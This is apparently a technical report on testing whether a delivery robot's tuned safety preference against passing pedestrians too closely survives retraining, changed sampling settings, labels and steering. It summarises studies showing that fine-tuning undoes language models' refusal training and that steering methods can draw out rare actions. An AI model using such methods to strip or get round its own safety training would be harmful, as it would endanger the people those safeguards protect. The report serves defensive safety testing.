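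Peng and colleagues' benchmark is a good model for the runs. It changes one factor at a time, such as an object's colour, its position or the room, and keeps the safety rule fixed, so the tester can attribute a change in the violation rate to that factor. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) also distinguishes changes made before a run from changes made during it. Tests of the delivery robot need both, for example rain from the start and a pedestrian who steps back halfway through a pass.

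Combinations of changes need testing too. In the navigation task, Tayal and Nambi's own robot had a safety cost of 6.9 in the familiar scene, 7.8 with new colours and 5.7 with new lighting, but 10.7 with both changes. Testing each change alone would have missed most of the increase.

A badly weakened preference is easy to detect. If the rate has risen to 13%, 22 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one close pass. Testing all 81 combinations of four factors with three settings each would then take 1,782 runs, far fewer than the 4,840 clean runs needed to bound one average at 0.062%. A partial loss takes more runs to find. At a g of 3, the rate is 1.2%, and the tester needs about 240 runs per combination for the same chance, so 22 clean runs are only a first screen.

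The report should give a separate line for each condition, with these figures:

- the number of runs in which the robot actually met a pedestrian
- the reference policy's rate of close passing and the tuned policy's rate, with their uncertainty
- the resulting g, if there are enough close passes to estimate it
- mistakes in steering, stalls and completed deliveries, counted separately.

Testers can report an overall average after the results for each condition if they state how common they assume each condition to be, but they should never report the average alone. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) gives a small example with simulated agents that had to remember a clue to choose the right action. When one of two hidden cases made up 98% of further training, the agents' average reward on that mixture stayed stable, but they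 did worse when the rare case became the common one.

The tester also has to state which rates come from a simulator. Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real robot arms in 12 matched combinations of policy, task and condition. Success rates in the two settings correlated at 0.91, but violation rates correlated at only 0.09. Some unsafe acts, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, occurred in both settings but at different frequencies. The company can therefore use a simulator to identify acts to watch for on the pavement outside the school, but it has to measure how often they happen on the pavement itself.

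## Test after further fine-tuning

A company that moves its delivery robots to another city will usually retrain them there. Retraining can weaken a learned preference everywhere, including on streets where the robots used to keep their distance, so testing the old weights in the new city is not enough.

Even small hardware changes can require retraining. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, put the VLA π0.5 on a two-armed robot that probably differed slightly, for example in its grippers, from the robots the model was trained on. The robot reached for the right cube 80% of the time but never grasped one. Training the model on demonstrations of picking things up largely fixed the grasp, but the robot then stopped putting objects down where instructed. In simulation, success on ten tasks the policy had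 already learned fell from 90.8% to 16.6%.

These figures measure skill rather than safety, but a preference can fade in the same way if the new recordings contain few situations that call for it. People who retrain a robot often lack the data they would need to rehearse the preference. For example, Garg and colleagues note that users of π0.5 receive the weights without the original training data. Li and colleagues list safety under continuous learning among the future directions for VLA research.

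### Safety loss after harmless retraining of language models

Most of the evidence on safety comes from chat models. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) recounts a 2024 report by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that retraining on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, can weaken a model's safety training. People who have a model's weights can also undo its safety training deliberately, but a well-meaning operator mainly needs to know that it can be lost by accident.

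Guo and colleagues, whose chat model lost its refusals after 100 ordinary examples, repeated the experiment with several kinds of safety training. The table shows how often versions of Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests before and after retraining on Alpaca:

| Safety training | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | 100, low-rank | 5,000, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
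| Plus 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Plus about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| DPO on safety preferences | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% | not reported | not reported |

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It protected the models much better when training used 100 examples than when it used 5,000. In the runs that changed all the weights, training on 100 examples took only 25 updates.

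The training was so harsh that after 5,000 examples without LoRA, the first three models scored only 28% to 31% on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test on which guessing would score 25%. No developer would have released them in that state. The results for Qwen2.5 7B are more convincing. After further fine-tuning on 100 examples, the version trained with about 10,000 safety examples had dropped only from 73.7% to 68.7% on MMLU, but it complied with 67.5% of harmful requests, up from none.

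Gentler training seems to do less damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 random Dolly examples, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. Guo and colleagues had measured 73.6% for the same model after only 100 Dolly examples. Guo's team used a learning rate (which scales each weight change) 2.5 times as high and a different set of harmful requests, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the training.

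How much safety training is lost also depends on the new task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks. It complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after training on maths problems, 46.4% after programming, and 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Bach and colleagues' results would suggest a different order, because the examples that most strongly affected the weights did the most harm, and these were often short-answer tasks such as classification. The type of task is therefore a poor guide to how much safety training it will undo, so a robot company should test with its own data.

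### Harmful retraining of a vision-language model

VLAs are built on vision-language models, so those models are a somewhat closer comparison. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist remarks. An automated judge rated the model's answers to unrelated questions from 0 (harmless) to 100. On questions with images, the average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7. Retraining on about 2,000 harmless examples lowered it only to 40.8.

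This involves new learning as much as the return of old behaviour, because the training data taught the harmful behaviour directly. A robot company would face a similar problem if it retrained on site recordings that contain close passes, so someone would need to check the recordings before calling them harmless.

The score on text-only questions was lower, at 41.2. When Gulati and Raval used a smaller set of added weights, the text-only score stayed at 1.2 while the score with images reached 39.1. A text-only test would have missed almost all of that change. Similarly, a VLA might still correctly answer questions about keeping its distance after its driving has changed, so the tester has to watch it drive.

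### Did safety training change only the first few words?

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that current safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, enough to start a refusal. Further fine-tuning that changes those words could then undo the safety training.

Guo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they made the retrained Llama models begin every answer with an apology, compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with about 10,000 safety examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256. They conclude that the models had retained their safety knowledge. However, the 2024 paper reports that starting with a refusal also makes a model without safety training about as safe as a model with it. The apology may therefore work even if nothing from the safety training remains.

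The training method also affects how far the change extends. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to answer, and the resulting changes are spread across the whole assessment.

A chat model can refuse a request and stop, but a robot has no exact equivalent. When it faces a pedestrian, it has to do something, and even standing still can be dangerous in the middle of a road. A robot also selects actions repeatedly. Garg and colleagues' robot, for example, carries out 25 actions and then takes a new observation.

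The closest equivalent may be the delivery robot's choice of path, perhaps ten metres from the pedestrian. If tuning changed only that choice, a robot that starts halfway through squeezing past the pedestrian will carry on, much as the reference policy does. If tuning also changed what the robot does after choosing a path, it will slow down or back off. A tester can check this in a simulator before any retraining. If the robot carries on, its preference depends on a single decision, which retraining might easily disturb.

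### Do models drift back towards their original data?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are elastic, meaning that further training pulls them back towards the behaviour of their original training. Their argument treats a model as a way of compressing data:

1. An ideal code gives an item a length of −log₂ of its predicted probability, so a model that predicts data well also compresses it well.
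2. A model trained on several datasets acts as one compressor for all of them. Its capacity is limited, and it saves the most space overall by fitting the largest dataset well.
3. Suppose the original dataset is k times as large as the safety dataset, and a small third dataset joins them. Under certain assumptions about how the data are distributed, the model's fit to the safety data changes roughly k times as fast as its fit to the original data.

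If the delivery company had 5,000 hours of demonstrations and 5 hours of preference clips, k would be 1,000, and the preferences would be much easier to disturb than the habits. But the proof assumes the model trains on all three datasets together. In practice, retraining usually uses only the new data, so it doesn't reward the model for still fitting the old data.

In experiments, Ji and colleagues trained two language models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline later levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more original training. But unsafe answers would push a model towards unsafe behaviour even without elastic pull, so these results don't explain the loss after harmless retraining.

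In another test, a model was easier to train towards an earlier stage of its own training than towards a later one. The difference was sometimes tiny on safety data, with losses of 0.2320 and 0.2327 in the two directions.

Bach and colleagues tested the idea with harmless data and found modest support. After Qwen was retrained on random Dolly examples, its output probabilities were closer to the original model's (KL divergence of 0.15) than to the safety-trained model's (0.23). Llama 3.1 8B stayed much closer to the safety-trained model (0.11) than to the original (0.55).

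Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found the effect in both directions, as models trained to misbehave also recovered after a few steps of harmless training. They also found that models whose safety training used uniform answers lost their safety faster than models trained on varied ones, even when the retraining data were harmless. This difference doesn't follow from Ji and colleagues' argument, which concerns the amount of data. If the difference holds for robots, a company should collect preference clips from many kinds of street and pedestrian, not thousands from one junction.

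For a robot, it matters which data the policy drifts back towards. The text and images used to pretrain a VLA contain no recordings of a delivery robot squeezing past people, and a policy that returned to them completely could not drive. Only a return to the demonstrations would restore the habit of passing too close, and the rate of close passes should then rise towards the reference policy's rate but not exceed it.

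Guo and colleagues' results show both a return of this kind and a larger change. On one set of harmful requests, extra safety training raised the refusal rate from 44.8% to 90.5%, and retraining on 100 examples brought it back to 47.0%. On the set used in the table, the model with about 10,000 safety examples complied with 59.6% of requests after retraining, compared with 6.2% for the developer's version. The developer's version already had safety training, so the model may have returned to a still earlier state. Someone testing a robot therefore shouldn't assume that the reference policy's rate is an upper limit.

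### Or is it ordinary forgetting?

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one. Alssum and colleagues treat safety as one such skill, and methods developed to prevent forgetting worked well in their experiments. But the most effective methods rehearse safety examples during retraining, which would help regardless of what caused the loss of safety.

Guo and colleagues think that safety is more fragile than other skills. They trained Llama on science questions and then on 100 Alpaca examples, after which its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller change than the collapse in refusals. But the model had scored 92.6% before the science training, so its skill evidently came from earlier training. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a recently learned skill survives.

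Forgetting is also the explanation with the most direct support on robots, from Garg and colleagues' experiments. A policy can forget a habit as well as a preference, so retraining might even make close passes less common. The outcome is hard to predict because safe and unsafe modes share skills. Squeezing past a pedestrian and driving safely along a narrow passage both need precise steering close to an obstacle. Training on recordings from a city with narrow pavements could therefore strengthen both behaviours, even if nobody in the recordings passes too close to a person.

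The pattern of failures can help distinguish these explanations. If the robot is forgetting in general, it should also get worse at other skills that the new data don't cover, such as crossing roads. If it is reverting to the behaviour it learned from the demonstrations, it may keep those skills, but the operators' other habits may also return.

### Measurements on robots

Peng and colleagues measured safety before and after fine-tuning π0.5 on demonstrations that a program had checked for violations. Among the runs in which the robot touched a relevant object, the share with a violation fell from 54% to 21%. But the robot also attempted the tasks more often, touching a relevant object in 84% of runs, up from 41%. As a result, the share of all runs with a violation fell only from about 22% to 18%.

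This experiment tested whether new training could make a robot safer, not whether an earlier preference would persist after further training. Testing persistence requires a policy that has already been made safer. Tayal and Nambi's method, for example, cut safety costs by 57% on average across five benchmarks. A researcher could retrain one of the policies it produced on harmless demonstrations of a new task and measure how much of the improvement remains. The same experiment with a preference-tuned policy would directly address the delivery company's question.

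### Running the test

The company should retrain its robot with the data and settings that it plans to use in practice:

1. Label the site's recordings and remove any close passes.
2. Measure the tuned policy on both the old streets and the new ones before retraining.
3. Retrain it, saving a copy after 25, 100, 400 and 1,600 updates, since the language models changed so quickly.
4. Test each copy on both sets of streets, counting close passes, steering errors, stalls and completed deliveries separately.
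5. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds and with each mitigation under consideration.

If possible, the tester should put the reference policy and the filtered-data control through the same retraining. The test should include the old streets, because a robot that will later return to them may have lost its preference there.

The raw rate of close passes can hide the early part of a loss. For a single choice between a safe and an unsafe action, the formula of Huang and colleagues simplifies to

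change in s ≈ η × s(1 − s) × F

where s is the probability of the safe action, η is the learning rate and F is the net push from the update. When s is close to 1, the factor s(1 − s) is tiny, so the rate barely moves at first. The log-odds of the safe action, however, change by about η × F at every update.

Suppose that a robot with a habit of making close passes 20% of the time starts with a g of 6, and that g falls by 1 every 25 updates. Its rate of close passes would rise from 0.06% to 0.17%, 0.46%, 1.2%, 3.3%, 8.4% and finally 20%. g may not fall this steadily in practice, but in this example half of it is gone when the rate is still only 1.2%, which is a good reason to plot g as well as the rate.

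If 240 runs contain no close pass, the rate is probably below about 1.25%. That puts g above about 3, but the test can't detect a fall from 6 to 4. The tester can look for earlier losses by replaying a fixed set of recorded encounters to each copy and measuring how likely it is to begin a squeeze. Testing the starting policy and four copies, with three random seeds and four training methods, takes 14,400 runs at 240 per test, most of which will have to be simulated.

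### Mitigations during retraining

Alssum and colleagues compared several ways of protecting safety while Llama 2 learned a new skill:

| Protection | Complied after maths | Maths problems solved | Complied after programming | Programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Replay safety examples and match the old outputs (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Match the old internal activity on the new data (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
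| Merge the weights of the old and new models (MagMax) | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Penalise changes to important weights (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

For the replay method, they stored safety examples equal to 5% of the new data. For a robot with 500 new clips, that would be 25 encounters from the preference data. The company could store the observations with the tuned policy's action probabilities and penalise changes to those probabilities. Twenty-five encounters would cover few kinds of street, so a robot may need more.

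Matching the policy's old internal activity needs no stored examples, so it would suit an operator who has only the weights. But it protects the policy only on the new data, so clips without pedestrians may do little to preserve its behaviour around pedestrians. In the maths experiment, when 20% of the new data were harmful, compliance rose to 55.6% under this method, compared with 3.5% under replay. An operator who uses it therefore needs to be especially careful to remove close passes from the new data.

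Protection can also make a model too cautious. When a tenth of the maths data were harmful, the model protected by replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the unprotected model refused 1.3%. A robot might similarly stall in front of every pedestrian, so the test counts stalls.

Other methods change the training examples or how the model learns from them. Bach and colleagues kept only examples with a moderate effect on the weights, and Qwen's compliance rose to 5.8% instead of 12.7%. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes a method that protects the probabilities of the first few words during retraining. The method could apply to a robot only if the preference depends on a few identifiable early actions.

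An operator without the preference data can use recordings of the robot's own runs as rehearsal data. Garg and colleagues ran the original policy on the new robot and mixed the recordings in equal parts with the new demonstrations. In simulation, success on the old tasks recovered from 16.6% to 70.6%. They discarded runs with unsafe contact. The delivery company would likewise have to discard close passes, or it would train the robot on them again.

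The company could also repair the preference afterwards. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after retraining on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 safety examples did so after retraining on 5,000. But good behaviour after a repair may not last. Huang and colleagues found that models that had learned to misbehave and then recovered through harmless training relearned the misbehaviour faster the longer they had originally trained on it. A robot that has had a quick repair therefore needs the same test again after its next update.

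## Test with other instructions, noise and sampling settings

A tuned robot can also start behaving differently without any retraining. A policy computes its next action from its weights and from everything else the software feeds it, so the same weights may drive carefully under one configuration and squeeze past people under another. Apart from the current camera images, these inputs can change:

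- the instruction, and any labels attached to it, such as a requested speed or quality
- the history, meaning recent images and positions
- the random noise from which a diffusion or flow policy starts
- sampling settings such as temperature and guidance strength.

Developers usually tune a policy under one or a few configurations, so the g in the odds formula can differ between configurations, as it can between streets.

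### Temperature and guidance

Temperature applies to policies with action tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. For a single choice between two modes, this raises the odds to the same power. The robot whose share of close passes fell from 20% to 0.062% at a g of 6 would have a share of 0.72% at a temperature of 1.5, and 2.4% at 2, about 39 times the tested rate. At 0.5, its share would be about 1 in 2.6 million. These figures are rough because a real manoeuvre takes many tokens, but a developer who tests at a low temperature and deploys at a higher one will underestimate the risk.

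At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. The robot therefore stops making close passes in places where waiting is the more likely choice, but makes one every time where squeezing past is more likely.

Guidance works with labels. The developer trains the policy both with and without a label such as "fast", by leaving the label out of some training examples. At run time the software makes both predictions and moves from the unlabelled one towards the labelled one, and often beyond it. In idealised form,

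guided odds = odds without the label × (odds with the label / odds without it)ʷ

where w is the guidance strength and w = 1 is ordinary use of the label. Suppose the robot passes too close in 20% of encounters without a label and in 2% with the label "careful". At w = 2 the rate falls to 0.17%. But if the label is "fast" and raises the rate from 20% to 30%, a w of 3 raises it to 56%. Guidance amplifies whatever went together with the label in the training data, including things nobody asked for.

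*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) warns that strong guidance can push actions to the edge of the policy's range and make the robot aggressive, and mostly avoids using it. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses settings that correspond to a w of 2.3 to 3.2 in the formula above to get strong performance on dexterous tasks.

### Policies that learn bad behaviour under a label

The robotics company Physical Intelligence built both of these models and deliberately trained them on poor data. The 2025 model trains on examples labelled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether a second network rated the action above a threshold for the task. Together with practice on the robot, this more than doubled how many times per hour the robot completed some of the hardest tasks. The 2026 model trains on failed episodes too, with labels for speed, mistakes and quality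 (from 1 to 5). When running the model, Ai and colleagues always request quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only about 15% of the recorded episodes beat. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) and *DistAL* (2026) also train robot policies with quality labels.

A policy conditioned on good and bad labels keeps the bad behaviour because it is trained to reproduce bad actions when given the bad label. Preference tuning under the good label might leave behaviour under the bad label largely unchanged.

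The policy also learns to act without a label, since both Physical Intelligence models are sometimes trained with the label missing. Without a label, an ideal imitator reproduces the overall mix of good and bad demonstrations. Suppose operators pass too close in 1% of the encounters labelled good and 21% of those labelled bad, and a tenth of all encounters are labelled bad. The imitator would then pass too close in 3% of encounters when the label is missing, so a software fault that drops the good label would triple the rate of close passes.

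It is also doubtful whether a "good" label means the behaviour was safe. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues' reward subtracts one point for every time step and a large amount for failure, so a close pass that saves three seconds would tend to earn a positive label unless somebody counts it as a failure. They also label every human correction positive, along with every demonstration in the first round of training on a new task, so a hurried operator's habits would be labelled as good examples. Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, acknowledge that labels based on progress towards a goal do not explicitly encode safety.

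The effect of a label on the robot's actions varies a lot. In two of Yan and colleagues' models, adding the top label changed task success by between −2.4 and +1.9 percentage points compared with no label. Whether it helped or hurt depended on the model and on how they had fine-tuned it. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect of a label written into the prompt can weaken before it reaches the part of the network that generates actions. When they fed the label directly into every layer of that part, success rose from 70% to 90% at stacking bowls and from 40% to 57% at hanging a key, in 30 runs each. Feeding labels in this way should also strengthen the effect of a bad label.

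Nobody appears to have published a test of how much bad behaviour a robot VLA reproduces when someone selects the bad label. This is the obvious first test for this kind of policy, and it takes no more resources than an ordinary run.

### Instructions and history

A change of wording may have no effect because the robot barely uses the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA with the instruction hidden, and the model still succeeded in 44.6% of runs over 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that could read the instruction. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 succeeded in 96.4% of simulated tests when only the wording changed, but in 26.0% when the goal changed. In a familiar scene, such policies tend to do what the demonstrators always did there.

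If a tester rewords the delivery instruction and sees no new close passes, they have therefore learned little unless the robot also responds to an instruction that should change its route. Newer models respond more to wording. Ai and colleagues told their robot to put rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of its training data, and it did much better than two earlier models. With a robot like that, "hurry, the customer is waiting" might well bring back some of the hurried operators' driving. People can also deliberately search for wordings that make a robot misbehave, which requires separate security testing.

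Earlier camera images can have a similar effect. The π0.7 model receives up to six from each camera, taken one second apart. If they show the robot speeding up towards a narrow gap, the operators who drove like that in the recordings probably went on to squeeze through, and a model trained to imitate them will predict the same. This could happen in ordinary use, when a remote operator drives hastily and then hands control back to the model.

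### Choosing the noise

Noise steering shows how much a frozen policy can do that it doesn't usually do. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DSRL. It uses samplers that add no noise after the start, so the observation and the starting noise together determine the action. As in the noise-based search for modes described earlier, a small network picks the noise for a frozen policy, but DSRL trains that network by reinforcement learning and rewards it only for succeeding at the task. DSRL doesn't need access to the policy's weights.

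On a simulated pick-and-place task from the Libero benchmark, DSRL raised the success rate of π0, an earlier VLA from the same family, from about 20% to about 100% after roughly 10,000 samples. Two methods that adjusted the policy's finished actions did not improve π0 much. On real robots, 80 practice episodes with DSRL raised π0's success at switching on a toaster from 5 of 20 attempts to 18 of 20. A smaller policy, trained on ten demonstrations, put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts before DSRL and 9 of 10 after.

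Wagenmaker and colleagues also steered policies trained on demonstrations by experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators. Steering worked less well at first on the policy trained on the inexperienced operators' demonstrations, but that policy soon caught up with the others. A policy that mostly acts badly can thus contain enough good behaviour for an external method to select. It seems just as plausible that an external method could select bad behaviour from a policy that mostly acts well, but they didn't test this.

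DSRL started with a policy that already succeeded in 20% of runs, so it made a fairly common behaviour dominant. A close pass, at a rate of 0.062%, would occur in only about one of 1,600 random runs, giving a learner far fewer examples to learn from.

A fixed random seed can hide unsafe behaviour from a tester. If the software restarts its random number generator from the same seed for every delivery, the robot always draws the same sequence of noise, and even a thousand clean runs test only that sequence. A later update that changes the seed could put the robot into a mode that the test never sampled.

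### Pushing the action while it forms

Gökmen and colleagues found that noise gave too little control for many failures. Their method, Contrastive Direction Steering (CDS), makes a small adjustment at every refinement step without changing the policy's weights. It first learns 64 directions from unlabelled demonstrations, choosing them so that each changes the policy's predictions in the same way across scenes and differently from the others. A person or a vision-language model then marks a target position, and the software calculates how strongly to apply each direction to move the robot's hand there.

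On 62 simulated tasks that π0.5 usually fails, steering raised success from 5.3% to 20.6%. It also raised a real robot arm's score from 32% to 79%, with partial successes counting as half. Steering lowered success where the policy was already right. When only the objects' appearance changed, success fell from 86.5% to 73.2%.

Gökmen and colleagues show that the push reweights the policy's own distribution over actions a:

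steered(a) = original(a) × f(a)

log f(a) = ∫₀¹ [∇·(p_τ Δv_τ) / p_τ](x_τ) dτ

Time τ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished action). At each moment, the network predicts a velocity that moves the sample, and Δv_τ is the change the push makes to that velocity. The density of unsteered samples is p_τ, and x_τ is the steered path that ends at a. The integral adds up how much probability the push carries onto that path. The result has the same form as the formula for preference tuning, with f(a) in place of exp(r(a)/β)/Z.

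Since f is finite, an action with zero probability before steering still has zero probability afterwards. Gökmen and colleagues conclude that steering reuses motions the policy already has. That is true mathematically, but it rules out very little, since a flow policy, like a diffusion policy, gives practically every action some density. When they checked the formula on π0.5, steering typically changed the density of an action sequence by a factor of about 10⁷²⁷, spread over the sequence's 320 numbers. The original policy would never have produced such a sequence in practice. (The proof also covers only an idealised continuous sampler with a push fixed in advance, although the formula matched their numerical check closely.)

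They also explain why a confident policy barely responds to noise. Let Ψ_τ be the distance the finished action moves per unit of a small change in the sample at time τ, so that a small change δ in the starting noise moves the action by Ψ₁δ. A confident policy sends most starting noises to nearly the same action, so Ψ₁ is tiny. In π0.5, changing the noise by one unit moves the action by about a thousandth of a unit in each dimension on average. But near the end of refinement the sample is almost the finished action, so a change then moves the action directly.

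In one scene the instruction asked for the butter, and π0.5 picked up something else with all 32 random seeds. With the push, it picked up the butter in 26 of 32. Searching for better noise worked, but slowly. On a subset of runs from the 62 tasks, 100 search steps per decision gave 15.6% success and took 9.8 seconds. Using two steps to adjust the strength of the push gave 19.9% success in about half a second.

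This fits with DSRL's success, because it started from policies whose noise already led to the right action fairly often. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that noise steering learns quickly when the original policy covers the best actions well, but has difficulty finding new behaviour. Preference tuning can make a policy more confident, so a preference-tuned robot may pass a test with many random seeds simply because noise hardly changes its actions.

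### From rare useful actions to rare unsafe ones

Both steering studies brought out useful actions. The researchers did not try to produce unsafe actions in either study, or start from a policy that preference tuning had made safer. However, neither method requires the action to be useful, since DSRL maximises whatever reward the experimenter chooses and CDS moves the hand towards whatever target the software receives. The same methods could therefore bring out rare unsafe actions, but this is an inference that still needs to be tested on a tuned policy.

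Even when a test produces unsafe behaviour, the test itself may have caused it. If a tester shifts the delivery robot's path half a metre towards a pedestrian, the robot will pass half a metre closer, even if it was trained only on careful driving. The tester should therefore compare how large a shift it takes to make the robot and its filtered-data control behave unsafely.

*PrefPI* gives the clearest evidence that an elicited behaviour need not have been stored. It repeatedly collected a policy's own runs, trained a labelled version on the preferred ones, and used guidance to go beyond them. On a real robot, 150 judged runs over three rounds raised the height at which the arm carried a cube from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. In simulation, the researchers trained one starting policy on artificial demonstrations that carried a bowl at 12.5 to 17.5 cm, and another on demonstrations at 14 to 16 cm. The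 first eventually reached about 24 cm and the second about 20 cm, well above any height in their demonstrations. The first policy, whose demonstrations were more varied, also stayed more reliable, succeeding more than 85% of the time compared with about 50% for the second.

PrefPI retrained the weights in every round, so its results don't show how much changing the settings alone could alter the policy's behaviour. In the same study's tests of unusual behaviour, DSRL hardly changed what the policy did. But guidance is also a run-time setting, and it extrapolates in the same way at each step. If a close pass appears only at a guidance strength of 5, the guidance may have produced it, rather than the policy having learned it from the demonstrations.

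### A test grid for real settings

The grid should contain only settings that customers, operators or engineers can change, including by accident. Noise search and internal pushes are useful in research, but nobody applies them to a delivery robot in ordinary service.

| Setting | How it changes in practice | Values to test besides the default |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A customer's note or an operator's request | Reworded; asks for haste; missing |
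| Labels | A menu choice or a software fault | Fastest speed; lowest quality; no label |
| History | A restart or a handover from a remote operator | Empty; ten seconds of hasty driving |
| Sampling | Engineers saving computing time | Highest temperature allowed; fewest refinement steps |
| Guidance | Engineers improving performance | Off; highest strength allowed |
| Action scaling | New hardware or the wrong settings file | Two other supported files |

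The last row is easy to forget. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) points out that software must rescale a VLA's outputs, using a separate settings file, before they become physical movements. With the wrong file, the same outputs can produce different movements.

Some rows will not apply to every robot. For instance, a flow policy has no token temperature, and a missing label doesn't need testing if the software won't start without one. Every run should use a fresh random seed.

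Changing one setting at a time across all six rows takes 15 conditions, the default plus 14 other values. At 240 encounters each, the same number as in the tests after retraining, that is 3,600 encounters. Testing every combination would take 1,296 conditions, so the tester should first change one setting at a time, then combine the ones that raised the rate. Speed labels and guidance should be varied together from the start, because guidance multiplies a label's effect.

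As on new streets, the reference policy should be tested under the same conditions as the tuned policy. Suppose that with the fastest speed label, the reference policy squeezes past in 40% of encounters and the tuned policy in 1%. Then g is about 4.2, down from 6, so the tuned policy's higher rate comes partly from a weaker preference against squeezing past and partly from the label, which also makes squeezing past more common in the reference policy. The company has to deal with that 1% whether or not the robot learned the behaviour from the demonstrations, because a customer in a hurry could trigger it.

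## Choose a way to remove the behaviour or block it

Once a test shows that the delivery robot still squeezes past people in some settings, the company has to remove the behaviour or block it. It can delete the close passes from the demonstrations and retrain, edit the trained network to erase them, train the robot further under an explicit limit on unsafe acts, or add a separate guard that overrides dangerous movements.

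| Option | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and retrain | The policy never imitated the deleted acts | A full training run, and some skill | Labellers miss some of the acts |
| Unlearning | Nothing formal | Some skill, and much tuning of settings | The behaviour may return after retraining or compression |
| Reinforcement learning with a safety limit | Nothing outside the simulator, and there only an average near the limit | A good simulator and millions of practice steps | The simulator lacks the hazard, or the limit is too loose |
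| Runtime guard | The robot brakes whenever the guard senses a hazard it has a rule for | Slower trips and more stops | The guard has no rule for the hazard, or can't sense it |

### Delete the unsafe demonstrations and retrain

Retraining on filtered demonstrations produces the filtered-data control itself, so if the filter catches every close pass, the habit counts as removed.

Filters rarely catch everything. If operators squeezed past in 20% of encounters and labellers find 95% of those recordings, one in 81 of the remaining encounters is still a close pass. An ideal imitator would then squeeze past 1.2% of the time, about twenty times the 0.062% rate that the robot reached after preference tuning.

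Checking recordings by hand is also slow, so researchers have looked for ways to score demonstrations automatically. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how a robot's success would change if training gave one demonstration slightly more weight:

1. Run the policy and mark each rollout +1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For every demonstrated action a in situation s, and every action a′ that the robot took in situation s′, estimate how much extra weight on the first would raise the log-probability of the second.
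3. Add up these estimates for each demonstration, multiply those from each rollout by its +1 or −1, and average over the rollouts.
4. Delete the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrain.

The estimate in step 2 is called an influence function:

−∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ M⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, ℓ is the imitation loss on the demonstrated action, and M is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. The result is positive if learning *a* more thoroughly would also make *a′* more likely.

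Agia and colleagues tried this on the robot that always slid a recycling bin into place, which failed every time after they shifted the weight inside the bin. Their method traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations without data from any successful run. After retraining on the curated data, the robot picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. Filters based on demonstration quality did not fix the problem, because they rated the more varied pick-up movements as poor. Careful passes on a crowded pavement probably also vary more than quick squeezes, so a quality filter might delete the recordings of careful passes.

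The delivery company could look for unsafe demonstrations by giving a score of −1 to each close pass instead of each failed delivery. But Agia and colleagues needed only 25 to 100 rollouts because failures were common. If the robot squeezes past in 3% of encounters, 100 rollouts contain about three examples, so the company would have to run the robot mainly in places where it squeezes past often. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) avoids rollouts by scoring demonstrations on how they affect the loss on held-out recordings. These scores would be a poor guide if hurried operators also made the held-out recordings, since copying their habits would lower the loss.

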